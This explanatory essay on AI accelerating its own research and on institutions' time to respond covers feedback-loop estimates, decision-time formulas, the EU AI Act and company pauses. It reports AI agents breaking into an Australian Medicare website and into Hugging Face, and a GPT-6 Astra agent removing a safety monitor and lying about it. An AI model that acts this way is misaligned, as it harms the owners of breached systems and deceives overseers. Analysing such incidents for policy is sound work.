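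Factories may be a temporary obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories, power plants and more robots without human labour. But people would have to help build the first of these robots, so the expansion would start slowly.

They also argue that a delay of a few years between research and its results would postpone the century of progress but not prevent it. But ten two-year experiments that must run in sequence take twenty years, however many laboratories a field has.

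In a footnote, they test a more pessimistic assumption, that the pace of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort. This could happen if AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel and then have little left to do except wait for experiments. The ten-million-fold increase in research effort in the conservative scenario would then make progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this assumption.

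Progress may also be limited by kinds of thinking that AI can't speed up. Suppose the cost of training a model is split evenly between two procedures and AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other procedure costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve takes up nearly all the cost. If AI could write code and run experiments but not judge which questions were worth asking, millions of copies would contribute less than millions of researchers. The 25-fold growth rate in the number of copies would then greatly overstate the growth in their contribution to research.

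### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that invention is only the first step. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned them around electric motors, decades after the first power stations. On this view, better AI can arrive every few months while its effects on the economy take decades.

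Adoption figures partly support this. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will take more than four and a half years to reach 50 percent. If it instead follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 percent, it will take a little under three and a half years. METR's time horizon for AI models probably doubled at least once during those eight months.

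Firms can also use AI without becoming more productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, about as much as technology adds in one ordinary year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model.

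One reply is that the average firm matters little for the research-effort argument. A restaurant that ignores AI does not slow down a chemistry laboratory that uses it, and the AI companies have adopted their own products very quickly. But MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by productivity, and an unused invention does not raise productivity. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to rapid economic growth than to rapid invention. The objection is even weaker for weapons, because a new weapon can be dangerous when only one government has it.

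Another reply is that the share of firms using AI doesn't show how heavily some of them use it. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, growing far faster than the share of firms that use AI at all. A few customers may account for much of the spending, and their work could change long before most firms catch up.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at ICML, Narayanan (2026) defends the "normal technology" view but makes an exception for a future discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself. Even then, he argues, no single milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore depends partly on how much AI is speeding up its own development.

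### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is almost certainly taking on more of the research work at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. The tasks Claude leads may also be easier or less important than the ones people lead.

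Other measures show a similar trend. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. But the models still failed most of the complex debugging problems in company tests.

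AI progress has sped up by much less than the eightfold increase in code. Anthropic at first found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the company later acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR's study of Anthropic, discussed earlier, put the increase at 1.9-fold. According to a passage quoted in the Noahpinion blog essay *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

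Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. But people use this term for very different things. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and a company where people still lead most of the research does not meet that definition.

### Can the process sustain itself?

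A tool can help to improve itself without starting an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, from 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier, but the effect on later photocopiers was tiny. For progress to keep speeding up, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large.

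Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI meets this condition if the supply of chips and human researchers stays constant. They follow one improvement around the loop:

1. Algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, which raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model increases research effort by some percentage, which is the least certain step.
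3. Every extra 1 percent of research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient.

The loop sustains itself if the second step raises research effort by at least 1 percent. Since a gain of 0.065 points on the index has to produce that increase, a gain of one point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15 percent more productive.

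Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them roughly four times as productive, after the best Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025. A 9 percent gain compounded 16 times multiplies productivity by about 4. At that rate, an initial improvement of 1 percent leads to a second of about 0.6 percent and a third of about 0.35 percent, so the effect fades.

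Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. The calculation assumes that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper also lists an estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But Tom Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated how much Claude helped them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold increase over 16 points is about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose", and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

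Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from how much one trusts the engineers. If the METR survey is closer to the truth, the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model would have to be about three and a half to seven times stronger, which is near Naam's range.

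Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up, but METR's later findings at Anthropic contradict this. Even so, faster progress does not prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. In this model, AI progress can be rapid even if each round of feedback is weaker than the last. It can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up, as an epidemic can when there are still few cases.

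The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence in trying many fairly easy ideas. But a computer can check many proofs with little computing power, while testing an idea about AI often means training a model. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its computing power for research and development on experiments and other work besides the final training runs.

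METR's report nevertheless changed many forecasts. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz describes new, shorter timelines from the AI Futures Project and others. He gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance that AI capable of fully automating AI research will arrive in 2027. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had already described much of this progress.

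The conservative scenario reaches a tenfold speed-up without a self-sustaining loop, and such a loop would not guarantee one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. They think an acceleration is more likely to begin with the narrow abilities, in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics. AI might then solve old mathematical puzzles and design new materials while fields that rely on slow or ambiguous evidence advance at close to their old pace.

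## Does faster progress leave institutions too little time to decide?

If AI capability keeps doubling every few months, large new laws will probably come too late for problems that become serious soon after they become visible. Smaller measures can be much quicker. In a well-documented case from 2026, most of the delay came before the government knew anything had happened.

The argument that institutions will run out of time combines four claims:

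1. A problem grows with AI capability, and AI capability doubles every few months.
2. People notice the problem at one level, and at some higher level it is too late to act.
3. Institutions need longer to respond than the problem needs to grow from one level to the other.
4. A late or rushed response does lasting damage.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that hard decisions would come in quick succession, so a government could run short of time even if it could handle any one of them. Suppose ten major questions about technology arise each decade, and a legislature can settle only that many. If technology moves ten times faster and a hundred arise, ninety will still be waiting when the decade ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which would be far too slow.

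### Calculating decision time

The calculation for the lily pond works for any quantity that keeps doubling. Let W be the level at which people notice a problem, D the level at which acting is too late, and T the doubling time. The quantity reaches D after a time t for which W · 2^(t/T) = D, so

decision time = T · log₂(D/W)

Suppose governments notice a problem when AI models have a time horizon of 16 hours, and can no longer deal with it once the horizon reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. That tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. Governments would have 23 months to decide if the horizon doubles every seven months, 13 months if it doubles every four, and 10 months if it doubles every 89 days, the doubling time METR calculated for the period since 2024.

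These figures only illustrate the formula, because nobody knows the value of D for any real danger. Capability alone also does not cause harm, since a model that can do a month of programming work would still need access to something it can damage. Some dangers may depend on abilities that time horizons do not measure.

Raising the limit from 160 hours to 320 would give governments only one more doubling time. A ceiling on progress could matter more. If the horizon followed an S-curve with an early doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 200 hours, it would take 22 months to go from 16 hours to 160, instead of 13 with steady doubling. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would take 14 months. With a ceiling below 160 hours, the horizon would never reach 160.

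Exponential growth bias can make people think they have far more time than they do. Imagine an official who saw the horizon rise from 2 hours to 16 in the past year. That is three doublings, or one every four months, and at that rate the horizon will reach 160 hours in about 13 months. If the official extends a straight line instead, the horizon gains 14 hours a year and reaches 160 in just over ten years. A law that takes 40 months to pass would seem to arrive about seven years before the 160-hour mark, but it would arrive more than two years after it.

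A smaller error might not change the decision. An official who knows that the horizon is doubling, but thinks each doubling takes eight months, expects to have 27 months. That is twice the correct figure, but the official can still see that a law that takes 40 months would be late.

### How long do institutions take?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI systems that improve significantly from month to month with major laws that typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. The European Union's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period.

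Many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. Companies were due to meet its requirements for high-risk systems, whose mistakes could seriously affect people's safety or rights, from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, has moved these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The later date is more than seven years after the Act was proposed. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the delay gives policymakers more time to write the standards, tools and guidelines that companies need to comply. The two years between the Act's entry into force and the original deadline had not been enough for this work.

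The amendment was much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the finished regulation to 29 June 2026, about seven months later and five weeks before the old deadline. The amendment also added prohibited practices to the Act. European lawmakers can therefore change an existing law in much less time than they need to write one, at least when a deadline is close.

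International agreements can be even slower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force almost five and a half years after China's first nuclear test, and governments had known about the danger for much longer.

To finish before a quantity with doubling time T reaches a limit D, a response that takes time L must start before the quantity reaches D / 2^(L/T). The table applies this to the imagined limit of 160 hours. Two months is about the time Australia took to review an AI incident in 2026 and accept the recommendations.

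| Time the response takes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Australian review) | 131 hours | 113 hours | 100 hours |
| 7 months (AI Omnibus) | 80 hours | 48 hours | 30 hours |
| 40 months (AI Act) | 3 hours | 9 minutes | 44 seconds |

The two shorter processes could begin well after the warning at 16 hours and still finish in time. Work on a law that took as long as the AI Act would have to begin before the warning in all three cases. With a doubling time of four months, lawmakers would have to start when the best models could do only nine-minute tasks, a level that AI passed between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The 44-second figure should not be taken too seriously, because it assumes that the fastest growth METR has measured continues for more than three years.

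### Too early or too late

Lawmakers who start that early have to act on a prediction. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but know too little about its effects. By the time they know enough, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A related idea in law is the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. *The Moral Check* (2026) traces it to Collingridge and to a 2011 work by Marchant and colleagues, and illustrates it with a chart in which AI capability grows exponentially while institutional oversight grows in a straight line. The chart proves less than it seems to, because any exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line. The important question is when, and no one can work that out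 because capability and oversight have no common unit.

Collingridge's dilemma can arise without exponential growth, since even a technology that spreads slowly can become hard to change, as cars did once cities were built around them. Fast growth makes the dilemma worse because evidence goes out of date sooner. Suppose researchers need a year to test the best AI models and publish their results. If time horizons double every seven months, the tested models' horizons will be a little less than a third as long as those of the newest models when the study appears. If horizons double every four months, they will be an eighth as long.

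Rules can go out of date in the same way. Some governments and companies base how strictly they manage a model's risks on the amount of computing power used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can now also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers. A model could therefore stay below a rule's threshold for training and still be as capable as the models the rule was meant to cover.

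*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier international report on AI safety. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capability could even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The report therefore discusses ways to get evidence sooner, such as requiring companies to disclose more, giving outside researchers access and collecting reports of harmful incidents. These measures lower W in the formula. Each time the level at which people notice a problem halves, they gain one doubling time.

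The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes only a qualified case for acting before the evidence is clear. In its discussion of AI systems escaping human control, it says that waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time in scenarios where progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hide their real aims. It adds that policymakers must also consider the cost of preparation and the possibility that the danger never materialises.

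*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) puts more weight on the danger of waiting. It notes that scientists predicted damage from global warming and damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected either, and that these predictions led people to look for the damage. A good theory can therefore give a warning long before the harm is visible. But chemists could explain how certain gases destroy ozone, and nobody can explain equally well which AI capabilities will lead to which harms, so predictions about AI may deserve less confidence than those early warnings did.

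Some experts think law does not have to keep up with each new invention. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent calls the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". This expert sees regulation as setting out values and expectations that new technologies have to meet. A law against discrimination in hiring, for example, applies whether a manager or an AI model reads the applications. Lawmakers can write such a law without predicting the next model, although regulators still have to find out whether a model discriminates.

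### From a breach to the prime minister's office

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots, proposes measuring the time before authorities learn of a problem separately from the time they then take to respond. Documents that the government gave to parliament after the break-in make it possible to measure both delays in this case.

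Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, then found a way into the Medicare website early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

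| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 |
| From the record to the email | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| From there to the government's acceptance of a review | 52 |

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days to the email, because the breach happened on 18 June in American time. If AI time horizons were doubling every four months, they would have grown by about 60 percent between the breach and the email.

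OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the company's decision to write to a public mailbox. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

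The government now plans to make AI companies report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. In this case, a duty to report on the day of discovery would have saved about 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Shortening that stage would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely while they worked, or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it.

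The breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Albanese described the direct consequences as minor. The breach shows how quickly news of an incident is passed on, but it is weak evidence of how a government would handle a serious AI disaster. Officials might have responded faster to a disaster, and a more destructive attack would probably have been easier to notice.

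### When decision time is measured in hours

Cybersecurity is one of the few fields where the time to decide has a fairly clear start and end. It starts when someone discovers a software flaw and ends when an attacker uses it. A joint statement by Australia and its intelligence partners, summarised in ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), warns that AI is shortening this interval and that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months instead of years.

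According to HeadTopics, Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. It is unclear which flaws these figures cover or how anyone measured them. If they are roughly right, a government once had time to consult experts and change a regulation before attackers exploited a flaw, but a flaw discovered in the evening could now be exploited before most offices open the next morning.

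OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. The agency's security team saw it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily check of the mailbox, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. If a criminal had found the same flaw when the email arrived and needed 10 hours to exploit it, the attack would have begun about a day before anyone read the warning.

The agency needed someone to read the mailbox at night, or software that could recognise an urgent message and wake someone up. Passing laws faster would not have helped, and would be far harder to arrange. Much of the response to fast AI-driven threats could work this way, with lawmakers deciding in advance who may act, and technical staff or automated systems acting within hours.

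### Can institutions speed up?

Governments can make important decisions quickly when they have to. President Kennedy chose the naval quarantine of Cuba within six days of first meeting his advisers about the Soviet missiles. Australia's response to the OpenAI breach was slower, but faster than ordinary lawmaking. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November, two months after the email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It announced a new AI safety regulator, independent checks of AI models and large penalties for companies that break the rules.

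Both governments could act without passing a new law. Kennedy could give orders to the navy, and the Australian government could commission a review from its own agencies. But the Australian regulator and penalties still depend on legislation planned for 2027. The government had promised national AI laws for early the next year before OpenAI told it about the breach, as the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* records. The incident gave officials new material for a law they were already writing.

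In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill doubts that a legislature working around the clock, with members taking turns, would come close to keeping up with very fast technological change. A week has 168 hours, about four times a full-time working week, so even a parliament that never closed could not work ten times faster by this method alone. Politicians would also need time to agree to the arrangement.

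AI could help officials read submissions, compare drafts and spot mistakes. MacAskill expects companies to adopt this kind of help much sooner than governments, which have to deal with data privacy, procurement rules and the question of whether an AI model may legitimately exercise political power. If he is right, companies will speed up first, and the institutions that supervise them will fall further behind.

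Slow adoption may give governments more time to deal with some problems. A model that could replace most office workers would not do so immediately, and the share of American firms using AI has been rising by only about half a percentage point a month. For unemployment, D is therefore better measured by how widely firms use AI than by what the best model can do. Slow adoption offers little protection against cyberattacks, because a single agent was enough to break into the Medicare website.

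### Are old laws enough?

Institutions need less time if existing law already covers a new harm. It is unclear whether Australian law covers the Medicare breach. ITPro notes that the law already prohibits breaking into computers, but HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

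The uncertainty may come from the question of who committed the offence. Burke said it should never be possible to argue that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests that the government worries about cases where an AI agent does something criminal that no person intended. The review proposed a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Prosecutors would then not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in.

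Nobody tested the old law in this case. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not started investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime to it, according to HeadTopics. A better law would not have changed that, so legal action was delayed at least partly because people did not use the procedures they had.

Existing law can therefore reduce the number of urgent decisions, but some will remain. It works best where the harm is familiar and only the tool is new. It works less well where a legal rule depends on what a person knew or intended, or where nobody has had to decide the question before, such as what rights digital minds should have.

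### Does haste make decisions worse?

Even if institutions can decide faster, they may decide worse. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that extra time helps, while the Bay of Pigs suggests that time alone is not enough for a good decision. But these are only two cases from one government. To learn how much time pressure matters, researchers would have to give similar groups the same decision but different amounts of time.

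Having less time to decide should make an institution's estimates less accurate, because it has less evidence to use. The typical error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of independent pieces of evidence. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, a committee with a tenth of the time gets a tenth of the evidence, so its typical error is about 3.2 times as large. But if the technology moves ten times faster, evidence about it may also arrive faster, and the increase in error could be much smaller. The increase would be greatest for effects that take years to appear whatever the pace of technology, such as how children develop when they grow up talking to AI.

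Extra time helps only if people use it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, raised a similar concern about the government's plans, asking where the skilled people to carry them out would come from. A regulator without such people could spend two years on a decision without coming to understand the technology any better.

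## Which decisions can wait, and can more time be gained?

Institutions that are short of time can leave some questions until they have better AI advice, or they can try to slow AI down. Postponing a question works only if the advice arrives before the problem does, and advice on limiting concentrated power probably won't. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026, but only for days or weeks. By one estimate, a six-week delay at Anthropic will hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

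### When can a question wait?

Some people think AI will solve the shortage of time. They argue that no other preparation will have mattered if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) turns against people, and that people can ask it how to handle everything else if it does what they want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this argument. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand today helps patients only until that AI arrives.

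MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to wait, which amount to a test with three questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can help solve it?
2. Will an opportunity to solve it disappear before then?
3. Could work today make the help arrive sooner, improve it or get it to more people?

If all three answers are no, the question can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies.

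Opportunities can disappear because early rules tend to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some steps, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing a president, take years however good the advice is.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. They could agree now to share power equally whoever wins. Each country gets half on average either way, but the second half of the world's resources is worth less to it than the first. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, half of everything is worth 71 percent as much as all of it. Each country prefers the agreement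 until it puts its own chance of winning above 71 percent, which could happen long before the race is over.

This calculation assumes that the winner keeps its promise, but nobody may be strong enough to force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make promises easier to enforce, for instance through automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty. But the two countries would need to agree before that technology exists.

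Governments can also postpone the problem itself. If they agreed not to send probes to other stars without wide approval, they could put off deciding who owns those stars until they had better advice.

### Limits on power

Limits on concentrated power cannot wait. People who wanted to take over a country could use AI well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already hold some power. If such a group succeeded, it would also control the more advanced AI that everyone else had hoped to consult.

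The opportunity to prevent this will also shrink. Today, almost all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who could gain such power from AI, those people will have a reason to oppose limits on it.

Some of the work can start now. Governments can keep data centres and the chip supply spread across several democracies. AI companies can decide what a model should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. Decisions about how to share the wealth that advanced AI creates could wait longer, provided power is still spread widely enough for most people to have a say.

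### The legal status of digital minds

Decisions about digital minds, AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own, are a less clear case. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so later advice could greatly improve these decisions. Familiar rules may also fail badly. Suppose every running copy of an AI model had a vote in a country with 100 million human voters. If there were one million copies and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the human voters within seven months.

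But waiting could make some of the evidence for a later decision unreliable, because as long as AI systems are property, companies have a reason to train them to deny having feelings or to prefer servitude. Acting early is also risky, because AI systems with money and legal rights would find it easier to take power from people.

Deciding whether AI systems are conscious can therefore wait more safely than deciding how the law treats them in the meantime. MacAskill has suggested a provisional legal framework that expires after two decades, so that society can start again. If technology moved at ten times its old pace, those two decades would bring 200 years' worth of change, so the framework would have to expire much sooner.

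Better advice may not be enough either. MacAskill worries most that people will know what is right and not care. He compares this to factory farming, where information about animal suffering is easy to find but many people choose to ignore it.

### Deciding early

Lawmakers who decide early may commit to rules based on poor knowledge, as in Collingridge's dilemma. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he also thinks that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature, and that waiting that long could mean tolerating a lot of danger.

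Karnofsky recommends treating rules the way software companies treat products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it often. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its AI reaches a certain capability. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the first version is and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually answers the questions it left open.

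This approach makes mistakes easier to correct, but a company that is free to improve its rules is also free to weaken them.

### Rules triggered by a capability

With an if-then rule, people can decide in advance what to do without predicting when they will have to do it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger for society as a whole, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, people may get used to each small advance and never agree that something serious is happening.

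Such rules need a reliable measurement. Anthropic's own rating of how much of its research Claude leads would not be enough, because Claude could lead a project without replacing the people on it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more precise measure on 22 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants companies to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. No other developer had publicly agreed to this at the time.

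Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that a model can become more capable through reasoning without any change in its score. OpenAI's history shows that the second weakness is serious. Its score hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the length of task that the best models could complete grew from minutes to hours. A limit of 0.8 would not have stopped any of that progress.

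It is also unclear where to set the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Safety tests may not resolve this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware that they are being tested.

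A good test helps only if companies act on the result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards when models reach certain thresholds, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. The policy also used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This exception applies in close races, where the pledge mattered most because companies are then most tempted to neglect safety.

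A law could stop companies from changing their minds. But a legislature would have to pass it before the danger arrived, and officials would still need a test they trusted.

### Using AI to decide faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start now on building AI tools that check claims, make forecasts, teach politicians about important issues and help rivals negotiate. For example, two countries could let AI delegates exchange secret information, work out a deal and then delete everything except its terms.

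People can learn how far to trust an AI forecaster by comparing its forecasts with what happens. This is much harder for moral questions, such as how much the interests of digital minds should count, because no later event will show who was right.

Governments would also ask AI systems how to supervise AI systems. In October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. An adviser that behaved this way could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. Even a less deceptive adviser might tell politicians what they wanted to hear.

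Good advice from AI helps only if people accept it. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But AI can also change minds with false claims, and people who know this may start to distrust all arguments from AI, including good ones. Politicians also choose human advisers partly for loyalty, and they may choose AI advisers the same way.

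The easiest obstacle to remove may be that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters cannot easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Governments could change their rules and train their staff now, before they urgently need the help.

### The campaign to slow AI down

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter and takes pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide.

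Amodei (2026) joined the campaign in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

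Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The delay would also give the public more time to discuss how society should use AI.

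He does not propose to stop training models. His plan has three parts:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each leading company with access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of released models, but not from accidents inside a company, such as the Hugging Face attack.

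### What did the companies pause?

The pauses of 2026 covered different parts of the work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses.

| Company | Period | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release |
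| Anthropic | Summer | Several weeks | External cybersecurity tests and some riskier training tasks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models |
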